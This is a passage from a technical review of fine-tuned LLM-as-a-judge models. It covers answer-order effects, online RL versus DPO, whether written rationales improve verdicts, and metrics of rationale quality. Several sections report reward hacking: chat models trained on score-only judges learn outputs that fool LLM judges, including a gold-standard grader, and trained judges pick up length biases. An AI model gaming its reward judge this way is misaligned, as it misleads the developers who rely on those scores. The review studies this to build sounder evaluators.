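Most of these figures come from showing each pair of answers in only one order, which can be misleading. When Whitehouse and colleagues tested the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench, it was right in 67.4% of cases with the answers in one order and 42.3% with them reversed. The average, about 55%, is not far above guessing, and the model was right in both orders in only 32.3% of cases.

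Wang and colleagues ran six of SFR-Judge's seven pairwise tests with the two responses in both orders, and reported the better run for each judge. They did this for every judge they compared, so it doesn't obviously favour their own. But it raises the reported accuracy of any judge that does better in one order than the other, and a user who doesn't know the right answers can't tell which order is better.

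Con-J's older result looks different under a stricter test. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) retested the public version of Con-J on about 2,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3-Preference, alongside Qwen3-8B, a newer model with no judge training. The first three rows below are the paper's figures, and the rest are calculated from them, assuming every reply contained a verdict.

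| | Con-J | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original order | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| Same choice in both orders | 69.9% | 67.9% |
| Right in both orders | 51.1% | 53.6% |
| Wrong in both orders | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Choice changes with the order | 30.1% | 32.1% |
| Right in the reversed order | 66.1% | 74.1% |

In the original order, Con-J appears to be a point ahead of a model not trained to judge. When both orders count, it is 2.5 points behind. Its verdict changes with the order in almost a third of cases.

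By 2026, a developer could do slightly better on this test by using a newer model of similar size without training it, which shows how quickly such a gain can lose its practical value. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from Con-J's training, because Sun and colleagues did not retest its starting model, Qwen2-7B, and the training comparisons came from a different dataset.

Testing both orders can also make a gain look larger. On a large test with checkable answers, J1, which Whitehouse and colleagues trained with online reinforcement learning, was right 59.2% of the time in a single order, 4.5 points more than Llama-3.1-8B's 54.7%. It was right in both orders 39.1% of the time, 8.9 points more than Llama's 30.2%. Training had made its choices more stable as well as more accurate. When they rewarded the judge only for being right in both orders, its accuracy on that measure rose to 43.9%,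 but its single-order accuracy fell by almost a point.

For an 8B judge, how the developer poses the question can matter as much as the training. Whitehouse and colleagues asked the untrained Llama to score each answer separately and counted the higher score as its choice. The order of the answers can't affect the result this way, although the judge can give both the same score. It was right in 42.9% of cases on the same test, better than the first version of J1 and only a point below the version with the stricter reward. A version of J1 that scores answers separately reached 53.8% after training.

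### Online reinforcement learning against DPO

Since 2025, much of the work on training judges has moved to online reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues name DeepSeek-GRM, JudgeLRM and RM-R1 as other projects that took this route at about the same time as J1. Their paper has one of the cleaner comparisons with DPO, because they trained J1 on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner, which had two rounds of DPO. EvalPlanner is the judge from *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation* that writes a plan before it evaluates.

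The comparison includes both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a collection of tests for reward models. One part has 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, including those just described, and the other has 10,200 pairs on which people voted. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Untrained 8B | DPO 8B | Online 8B | Untrained 70B | DPO 70B | Online 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
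| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench, both orders | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 54.7 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

At 8B, online training scores higher than DPO on every test, by up to 12 points. At 70B it leads by at most 3.4 points, and DPO scores slightly higher on RewardBench. J1 did about equally well when Whitehouse and colleagues had it plan first, as EvalPlanner does, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the difference. A weaker model may benefit more from online training because it keeps making new mistakes that a fixed set of pairs doesn't cover.

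The last row shows that neither method made the 70B model noticeably better at predicting which answer people would vote for. Each training pair contained a good answer and one that was wrong or answered a slightly different question, so the pairs may teach a judge to catch errors without teaching it much about which answers people prefer.

*Think-J* compares offline training (DPO on a fixed set of pairs, plus an SFT loss) with online training by GRPO, again on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Llama judge scored 83.2% after offline training and 84.1% after online training, while the Qwen judge scored 83.3% and 85.3%. With about 3,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so the difference for Llama could easily be chance. The paper also reports poor results for PPO, an older online method that trains an extra model to predict rewards. But its PPO figures for Qwen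 are identical to its SFT figures in every category, which may be a copying error, so they are weak evidence about PPO.

A good part of the total gain came before online or offline training started. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 707 judgements written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. This raised Llama's accuracy from 68.8% to 76.5% and Qwen's from 77.4% to 80.0%. They had dropped R1's long reasoning from these judgements and kept only its closing explanation. When they kept the long reasoning, the ranking for Llama reversed, with offline training at 81.4% and online at 78.7%. So the starting examples can matter more than the choice between online and offline training.

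Repeating the offline rounds added little accuracy. On HelpSteer2, accuracy over three rounds was 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2%. On noisier data, it rose from 77.3% to 78.9%. A second round of self-rationalisation added only one point on RewardBench.

*FairJudge* still uses DPO, and *JURIST* (2026) trains judges of computer code with DPO, two related preference methods and GRPO. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) combines SFT and DPO, giving each stage examples of suitable difficulty. It reports leading results on RewardBench with 2% to 40% of the data other methods needed.

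Plain SFT may have failed in the small experiments of 2024 more because of their scale than because of a weakness in imitation itself. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu et al. (2026) repeatedly sampled judgements, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on those, using 2.5 million examples. They report that their 8B judge rivals larger ones trained with reinforcement learning, and that their 20B judge beats specialised judges of more than 70B.

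### General models and newer answers

A developer can also skip judge training and use a strong general model. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 68.9% on JudgeBench, where a verdict had to be correct in both answer orders, and 88.6% on RM-Bench. The 70B version of J1 scored 60.0% and 82.7%. J1 scored higher on RewardBench (93.3% to 90.6%), mainly because it did better on hard chat and safety. Specialised training seems to help most when a judge must apply standards or resist an attractive bad answer. On difficult problems, the judge must nearly solve the problem itself, and training on a few thousand preference pairs is unlikely to give it that ability.

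In Sun and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 72.5% on RM-Bench and J1's 8B version scored 73.4%. On JudgeBench, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, GPT-4o scored 59.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.8%, while the small judges J1 and Con-J scored 42.0% and 39.1%. Both commercial models date from 2024 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, so an 8B judge that matches GPT-4o in 2026 is cheap and useful but no longer at the frontier.

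Better models also create a problem for judges already in use, because the answers those judges assess keep changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models to judge answers from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy in both orders fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points in all nine combinations of model and training method. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points for judges trained with DPO, but by only 0.3 to 2.0 for those trained with SFT, so at least part of the loss came from out-of-date training data. Some of it may also be because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

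Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on questions they had seen in training and on questions they had not, using new answers in both cases. Nearly every judge did worse on the unseen questions, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. Judges trained with SFT usually lost less than those trained with DPO. Judges may partly memorize the correct results for training questions, which won't help them with new ones.

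## Whether writing the rationale improves the verdict

A rationale written before the verdict could make the verdict more accurate by serving as reasoning, because each token a language model writes can draw on the text before it. In the soldiers problem, a judge that has written "350 × 3 is 1,050, which leaves 950 metres" can use the correct figure when it picks an answer. A judge that replies with only "1" or "2" has to do the arithmetic internally before it writes anything.

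A rationale could also help as a training target. A model that learns to write "answer 1 subtracts wrongly" in the right places may get better at noticing wrong subtractions, and it could keep that skill when it writes no rationale at all. Both effects could be real. Neither is, if the verdict labels do all the work. The two effects predict different results when researchers remove or move the rationale:

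| Change | If the rationale works as reasoning | If it works as a training target |
|---|---|---|
| A judge trained with rationales gives only its verdict | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| A judge trains and works without rationales | Accuracy is lower, mainly on problems that need working | Accuracy is lower |
| A judge gives its verdict first, then its rationale | No better than the verdict alone | As good as with the rationale first |

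### Asking a trained judge for its verdict alone

Trivedi and colleagues prompted their trained judges to leave out the rationale. They also fine-tuned one judge on data without rationales. The correlations below are from BiGGen Bench.

| Training | Output | RewardBench | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with GPT-4's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without rationales | Verdict | 72% | 0.47 | 0.62 |
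| SFT with rationales | Verdict | 69% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SFT with rationales | Rationale, then verdict | 69% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| SFT and DPO with rationales | Verdict | 74% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| SFT and DPO with rationales | Rationale, then verdict | 76% | 0.52 | 0.65 |

On RewardBench, the self-rationalising judge, trained with DPO, scores seven points higher than the SFT judge when both write rationales and five points higher when neither does. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on writing a rationale at the time of judging. Rationales could be helping as training targets, but a simpler explanation is that DPO trained the verdicts directly. The comparison doesn't include a judge trained by DPO on verdicts alone, which would help to separate the two explanations.

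On scoring, however, removing the rationale lowers the self-rationalising judge's correlation with human scores from 0.52 to 0.48. This matches the SFT judge, so the gain from DPO disappears. The drop is only slightly larger than the test's sampling error of about 0.03. But the correlation with GPT-4's scores falls by the same amount, and the runs with and without the rationale use the same items, which removes some of the noise. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format, since this judge was trained only to give a score after a rationale.

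When both judges give only a score, the self-rationalising judge does at least as well as the SFT judge in Trivedi and colleagues' table. It gets 74% on RewardBench to the SFT judge's 69%, ties on human scores and is 0.01 ahead on GPT-4's. Yet they write in the text that it does significantly worse. They may have meant that it does worse without rationales than with them, which is true, though only by two points on RewardBench.

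The judge trained without rationales did better on RewardBench than the SFT judge trained with them. Trivedi and colleagues think long rationales dilute what SFT can learn from the score. The same concern motivated SFR-Judge's use of verdict pairs without rationales. So training a judge to imitate rationales doesn't necessarily make it better, even when it can use them as reasoning.

### Training without rationales

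Ye and colleagues trained and tested a version of Con-J that output only the number of the better answer, with no rationale. It scored 72.6% in text creation, 84.1% in mathematics and 71.0% in code, each within a percentage point of the standard Con-J. None of these differences is statistically significant, so on ordinary tests the rationale seems to have added nothing, either as reasoning or as a training target.

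Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers often contain the reasoning already. Both answers to the soldiers problem include the subtraction, so a judge only has to compare 1,400 with 950. If this is right, rationales should matter more when the answers give only a result.

The rationale did make a difference when the training data rewarded the wrong thing. Ye and colleagues started with mathematics pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. In some of these pairs, they then planted one of two misleading clues:

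- For format, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answer in simple everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language.
- For length, GPT-4o restated the correct answer without adding information, and they attached the restatement to the end.

A judge can get such a pair right by checking the mathematics or by following the clue. Ye and colleagues varied the share of pairs with the clue and trained Con-J, Con-J without rationales, and a scalar reward model on each mixture. When every pair had the clue, all three judges scored above 99% on the training data. The researchers then tested the judges on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the clue reversed, where the correct answer was the formal one or the wrong answer was the padded one.

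On the reversed pairs, Con-J without rationales did clearly worse than ordinary Con-J once the format clue was in more than a fifth of the training pairs, or the length clue in more than a third. The scalar model also did worse than Con-J when it learned from biased data. On ordinary pairs, the two versions of Con-J had similar averages, but those averages hid a large difference. These are the results on ordinary pairs after training with the length clue in every pair:

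| | Con-J | Con-J without rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| Correct answer is not longer | 58.7% | 47.1% |
| Difference | 9.2 points | 35.9 points |

Without rationales, the judge did worse than guessing on pairs where the correct answer wasn't the longer one. If those pairs made up half of the test set, it would still average 65%, slightly more than ordinary Con-J's 63%. A developer who looked only at the average might choose the judge that relies mostly on length.

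Ye and colleagues explain the difference using the sum over rationales from the section on training pairs. When a judge writes a rationale first, a bias in the labels acts partly on the rationale and partly on the verdict, so less of it reaches the verdict directly. The model's existing tendencies probably help too, because if most of its rationales discuss the arithmetic, few of those that DPO rewards will treat padding as a strength. When a judge outputs only one digit, there is no rationale for the bias to act on, so all of it acts on the verdict, and length is the easiest feature to learn.

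Some of the protection comes from what the model knew before training. Ye and colleagues found that, with the format clue in a third of the pairs, the untrained model got 85.6% of the reversed comparisons right where Con-J did better than the scalar model, but only 49.8% where Con-J did worse. Rationales may therefore help mainly by keeping the judge close to its original abilities, which is useful only if those abilities were good.

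This experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from learning to write rationales or from writing them during the test, because one version of Con-J did both and the other did neither. Testing the rationale-trained version on verdicts alone, after it had learned from the biased data, would help to settle this. The planted clues are also cruder than most real biases, which rarely point the same way in every pair.

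### Giving one judge's rationale to another

If rationales contain useful reasoning, they should help a judge that didn't write them. Ye and colleagues tested this by saving Con-J at several points in its training and putting its rationales into the prompt of the untrained model. The untrained model then chose the better answer more accurately.

One objection is that the rationale gives away the verdict. A reader can tell which answer to choose from "answer 1 subtracts wrongly" or from "answer 2 is clearer". Suppose the untrained judge is right 63% of the time, Con-J is right 85% of the time, and every rationale makes Con-J's choice obvious. If the untrained judge copied that choice in a random half of the comparisons, its accuracy would rise to 74%, however bad the reasons were.

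Rationales from GPT-4o helped about as much as those from the fully trained Con-J, although GPT-4o's verdicts in mathematics were ten points less accurate. This seems to count against simple copying, because a judge that only copied verdicts should have gained more from Con-J. However, when Ye and colleagues assessed the rationales, they dropped questions on which GPT-4o disagreed with the label. If they did the same here, GPT-4o was right about every remaining question, and copying its verdicts would have worked very well.

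A weak judge can be misled by bad reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tests judges that see the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% of answers without this reasoning and 93.6% with it, while its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The error rates imply that only about 36% of the answers were correct, so with the reasoning the judge accepted most of the wrong ones. This reasoning argues for one answer, whereas a judge's rationale compares two, but in both cases a weak reader may respond more to confidence than to content.

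Two controls would make the transfer test more convincing. Some untrained judges could see only Con-J's verdict, to measure the effect of copying. Others could see a fluent rationale for the wrong answer, to test how easily it misleads them. Without these controls, the test shows that Con-J's rationales carry useful information, but that information may just be the verdict.

### Verdict first, rationale afterwards

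A judge that gives its verdict before its rationale still writes the rationale but can't use it to reach the verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tried this order with judges that supply rewards for training other models. Each judge checks a medical or scientific answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it tells someone helping an unconscious person to go to hospital, and returns true or false for each one. The answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. They then used GRPO to train a small model on these rewards, with eight answers to each question.

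The judges gave a rationale before the verdict, a rationale after it, or the verdict alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues combined two judges with two small models and tested each trained model on two of four benchmarks per subject area, for 16 settings in all. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The averages below are calculated from their results.

| | Rationale first | Verdict alone | Verdict first |
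|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 0.341 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| Average score with GPT-OSS-20B as judge | 0.352 | 0.350 | 0.353 |
| Settings with the best score, counting ties | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Verdict-first judging did best in 12 of the 16 settings, including all eight with the weaker judge. With the stronger judge it did best in four of eight, and the averages were almost identical. Many of the individual gaps were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest gap was on a science test with the weaker judge, where the score was 0.346 with the verdict first and 0.302 with the rationale first.

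Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate rationale can anchor a weak judge's verdict. If the judge wrongly writes that an answer omits a warning, it will probably then mark the warning criterion as false. This can't happen if the judge gives its verdict before writing the rationale.

Anchoring could explain why the weaker judge did badly with the rationale first, but it can't explain why verdict-first judging also beat the verdict alone. In both of those formats, the judge gives its verdict before writing anything else. The difference must come from chance or from the prompt, since asking for a rationale may change the verdict. Comparing rationale first with verdict alone best isolates the effect of reasoning. Rationale first scored higher in seven settings and lower in eight, with one tie, so writing reasons beforehand had no consistent benefit.

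Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the verdicts themselves with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Verdict-first judging was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. With this format, judges correctly identified more of the criteria that answers met but fewer of those that answers failed, so some of the change was just leniency. In seven of eight settings, their rationales also supported their verdicts more often than when the rationale came first. This is unsurprising, because a judge can fit its reasons to a verdict it has already given, much as Con-J does when it gets a hint.

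A check with a larger model is less favourable than its summary suggests. When Qwen2.5-7B was both the judge and the model in training, the verdict-first format beat rationale-first by 0.001 to 0.009 in three of four tests but lost by 0.035 in the fourth, so its average was lower. Also, none of the judges in this study had trained on their own rationales, and such training might make a rationale less likely to mislead the verdict.

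### Reasoning judges as a training signal

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, found a large benefit from reasoning in judges that supply training rewards. It used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 were treated as correct. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match those scores. Some learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, then trained further with GRPO. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training a chat model, and the gold-standard judge graded the resulting model.

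Agreement in the table is 100 when two judges always give the same score and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Small judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Did the chat model do well with the gold-standard judge? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, score only, with criteria written by the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
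| 8B, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning from GRPO alone | 86.0 | No |

Chat models trained with score-only judges of every size eventually earned nearly the maximum reward from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving. Larger judges only delayed it. With judges that imitated the reasoning, scores from the gold-standard judge kept rising.

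The 4B reasoning judge was a much better training signal than the 14B score-only judge, even though it agreed with the gold standard less often on a fixed set of answers. That agreement did not predict the result because a model in training keeps producing new answers and, in effect, searches for those the judge gets wrong.

The benefit also depended on long reasoning. When the imitated reasoning averaged 43 tokens, agreement was 79.9 and reward hacking was severe. Agreement was 86.0 with about 200 tokens and 89.3 with about 980, which is nearly twice Con-J's limit for a whole judgement. Only judges with the longest reasoning consistently produced high-scoring chat models.

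However, the chat models got their high scores by learning to write outputs that fool LLM judges, rather than by giving better answers. The judges they fooled included the gold-standard judge and GPT-4.1, which grades a popular benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one such model and found the same trick throughout. The reasoning judges thus passed on the gold standard's preferences more faithfully, including its blind spots. That is an advantage if the gold standard is sound, but it isn't evidence that these judges were better at recognising good answers.

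The last row of the table matters most for judges that learn from their own rationales. A judge that developed its reasoning through GRPO alone, without examples from the gold-standard judge, led to the same reward hacking as the score-only judges. Reasoning from a better judge did help, but the training pairs in Con-J and self-rationalisation don't provide it.

### When the reasoning is worth writing

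Many recent models have a long reasoning stage that can be switched on or off, so researchers can test the same judge both ways. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that small Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 4B, were about ten points more accurate on RewardBench tasks with reasoning on, while using less than twice the computation. Giving the non-reasoning judges worked examples took over eight times the computation and improved accuracy only modestly.

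The effect of reasoning on verdicts varies widely by subject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 8B on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. Reasoning improved verdicts most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made those verdicts worse. In the failures they examined, the judge had broadened the question and based its verdict on irrelevant considerations. A judge that can't recall a fact also gains little from writing more about it.

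The effect of writing a rationale also depends on the judge's ability, but not in a consistent direction. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) told judges to skip the explanation and measured how consistent their verdicts were. On hard cases, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while some of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved. A strong model may do enough of the reasoning internally. But the weak 3B judge in the order study did better without a rationale before its verdict, so a weak judge may need to reason but do it too poorly to benefit.

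These gains of up to ten points come mostly from judges without special training, which may be why Con-J's results look so different. Training on verdicts can teach a judge some of what it would otherwise work out in writing. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the gap between reasoning and score-only judges narrowed sharply after fine-tuning, but it did not always close. When they trained 8B judges to choose between two answers, reasoning added 5.2 points before training (85.0% against 79.8%) and 4.8 points afterwards (94.8% against 90.0%).

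A written rationale is most likely to improve a verdict when the judge has to check something that isn't obvious from the answers and can usually check it correctly. Training with rationales is also worthwhile when the labels may reward length or style, even if an ordinary accuracy test shows no benefit. For a simple comparison with reliable labels, a developer can probably train a judge to give only the verdict and lose little accuracy, but people will then have no rationale to inspect.

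## What rationale quality means and how it is measured

A judge's rationale is only worth keeping for people to inspect if it is good, and researchers mean at least five different things by "good". The invented judgements below illustrate these meanings with the soldiers problem, where answer 1 wrongly calculates the remaining distance as 1,400 metres and answer 2 correctly gets 950. Each judgement is good in one sense but not in another.

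| Kind of quality | Judgement that has it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Readers prefer the rationale | "Answer 1 forgets to divide by the two remaining days, while answer 2 works carefully through every step. Better answer: 2." | Truth, because answer 1 does divide by two |
| Its claims are true | "Answer 2 shows one more step. Better answer: 2." | The expert's reason, which is the wrong subtraction |
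| It gives the reasons that experts give | "Answer 1 gets 1,400 metres where it should get 950. Better answer: 1." | Support for its own verdict |
| It supports its own verdict | "Answer 1 subtracts correctly and answer 2 doesn't. Better answer: 1." | Truth |
| It is faithful to what produced the verdict | "Answer 1 ends with a full sentence. Better answer: 1." (The sentence really did sway the judge.) | The expert's reason |

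A rationale could also have the first four qualities and still be unfaithful, if it described the subtraction error but length had decided the judge's choice.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and complain that many authors conflate the two. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that research on LLMs has overemphasised plausibility. Plausibility is also too broad a term for judging rationales. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers measure it either by asking people or by comparing an explanation with one that people wrote. The two methods can give different results, since readers may like a rationale that no expert would have written.

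Reader preference is the easiest of the five kinds of quality to measure, because researchers can show readers two rationales and ask which is better. Silva and colleagues report a 62% win rate for the rationales of the self-rationalising judge. But readers can miss errors, as they easily might with GPT-4's fluent praise for a wrong account of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases. Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests can disagree. Most of the recent measures for judges assess the other three kinds.

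### Rationale consistency: how many human reasons the judge gives

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, turned the annotators' written reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference into checklists for 1,000 comparisons and measured how much of each checklist a judge covers. They call the result rationale consistency. It takes four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' remarks into separate points. Its instructions are to keep specific faults, merge duplicates, and drop vague or conflicting remarks. Each comparison has between three and seven points, with an average of 4.4.
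2. The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. During testing, every judge must list the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. A grading model compares the two lists and scores possible matches from 0 to 1. A reason scores 1 if it fully makes the annotators' point, and 0 if it contradicts the point or is too vague to locate the problem.
4. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, and each human reason can be matched only once. The final score uses the set of matches with the highest total.

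For $N$ comparisons, where $H_k$ is the set of human reasons for comparison $k$, the formula is

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a set of one-to-one matches. The one-to-one rule stops a judge from getting credit more than once for one broad remark. If "answer A ignores the instructions" scores 0.25 against each of three human reasons, that remark adds 0.25 to the total, not 0.75.

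In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "powerful ads" for a game called Tips. The ads should say that playing in advance relieves stress, and they have a "count limit" of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both prefer answer B, as the annotators did, but for very different reasons.

| Human reason | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A never names the product | Given | Missed |
| Answer A uses hashtags, which don't suit the ads | Missed | Missed |
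| Answer A goes over 100 characters | Given | Missed |
| Answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Given | Missed |
| Score | 3/4 = 75% | 0/4 = 0% |

On the character limit, o3-mini wrote only that answer B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters" and that answer A doesn't mention a count. It accepted B's heading without checking it. The first ad in answer A is 119 characters long with its hashtags and 95 without them, so a judge that counted would have found a real fault. o3-mini also praised B's emoji and its clearly labelled options.

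The measure is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalise false reasons. o3 could have added two invented faults to its list and still scored 75%. A judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 71%, on a comparison with seven human reasons. Because GPT-5 keeps only faults, a judge that explains the better answer's strengths may get less credit than one that explains the other answer's faults.

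A valid reason also gets no credit if the annotators didn't think of it. For example, a judge could reasonably credit Answer B, an advertisement, for telling readers to "Get it now!", but that reason isn't on the checklist. The best judges score only around 40%, and it is hard to tell how bad that is without knowing how many of the pooled reasons one careful annotator would give.

The measure only compares written lists of reasons, so it can't show which reasons led a judge to its verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that it reveals "deceptive alignment", meaning that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. o3-mini's score of zero shows that it gave poor reasons, but not that it chose B because of the emoji. In its hidden reasoning, it might have counted the characters and then left this off its list.

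### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

Rationale consistency gives partial credit, whereas *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) passes or fails each rationale. A meta-judge, a model that evaluates another judge's judgements, reads a reference rationale, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly identifies them. If the reference rationale cites a calculation error in an answer and the judge's rationale criticises only its tone, the judge's rationale fails, even if both prefer the same answer.

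Let $c_i = 1$ if the judge's verdict on comparison $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $m_i = 1$ if its rationale matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i, \qquad \text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-m_i)}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad \text{fidelity score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i m_i$$

Spurious correctness is a share of the correct verdicts and the fidelity score is a share of all comparisons, so the fidelity score equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

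The figures below are for two judges on HelpSteer3, scaled to 1,000 comparisons and rounded. RRM-32B is a specialised judge and Qwen3-14B is a general model.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 747 | 741 |
| Correct, but the rationale doesn't match | 441 | 296 |
| Correct, and the rationale matches | 306 | 445 |
| Spurious correctness | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Fidelity score | 30.6% | 44.5% |

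The two judges are almost equally accurate, but Qwen3-14B gives the reference reasons far more often.

These figures depend on the quality of the references, all of which Gemini 3 Pro wrote. For HelpSteer3, it merged several people's reviews into one rationale. RewardBench 2 and the human-vote part of PPE have labels but no written reasons, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why. If it found no important difference, it was told to justify the label by minor factors such as tone or formatting. This method has the same weakness as the hints in Con-J's training, because a model can usually find something to say for either answer. When a PPE voter chose arbitrarily, Gemini still wrote a justification for the choice, and a judge that reaches the same verdict for a different but true reason counts as spuriously correct.

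Gemini 3 Pro, one of the judges being tested, also decided whether each rationale matched. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three datasets.

| Spurious correctness | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (next lowest) | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

On the last two datasets, the measure in effect compares the reasons Gemini gives when it knows the winner with those it gives when it picks the winner itself, so we would expect it to do well. Its lead on HelpSteer3 is harder to dismiss because people supplied the original reasons, though Gemini still chose how to merge them. Gemini had the best fidelity score on only two datasets. On PPE it scored 61.6%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's 64.0%, because it predicted fewer of the votes correctly.

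Lai and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching could penalise valid alternative reasons. They reply that the strongest models rarely mismatch, which suggests that good preference data has a fairly objective logic. This is some evidence that the references aren't arbitrary, but strong models may also agree because they share training data and tendencies. The results for weaker models are also ambiguous, since a mismatch could mean a bad reason or an unusual one.

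### Checking a rationale against its own verdict

Checking whether a rationale supports its own verdict does not require a reference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) uses GPT-4o to run this check on models that decide whether code meets a requirement. GPT-4o is told to ignore whether the code is correct and to label each rationale as consistent with the verdict, contradictory or unclear. It also records whether a contradiction is a "no" verdict with a rationale that defends the code or a "yes" verdict with a rationale that criticises it. Zhang, Li and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B for a similar audit, but also gave it the answer and the criterion.

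A judge can pass this kind of check and still be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They used a model to infer a verdict from each judge's rationale, then compared it with the judge's actual verdict and with the human preference. The judges' rationales often matched their verdicts even when people had chosen differently.

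Mikhailov and colleagues also compared the judges' rationales with the human ones by overlap in wording and by similarity of meaning, as measured by a language model. Overlap in wording is a crude measure because "answer 1 subtracts wrongly" and "answer 2 subtracts wrongly" are nearly identical as text but support opposite verdicts. This is presumably partly why they also tested whether the human and model rationales supported or contradicted each other.

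### DeCert: soundness, coverage and decision support

Sun and colleagues' method, DeCert (short for "decision-certificate supervision"), checks the verdict and also checks the rationale's content in two ways. It needs no reference rationale. The judge compares the answers on set criteria, such as correctness and clarity. For each criterion, it makes an observation about each answer and names a winner. Three scores between 0 and 1 then measure different faults.

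To measure soundness, a verifier model checks each factual claim against the question and the answers, and checks whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion can't score higher than any claim it depends on, and each criterion's score is the lowest score among its claims. But a criterion with no claims gets full marks, so a judge could get a high soundness score by writing very little.

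Coverage is meant to prevent this. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six important issues in the comparison, without seeing the judge's rationale or verdict. The score is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with sound claims. As in rationale consistency, one claim can't count for several issues.

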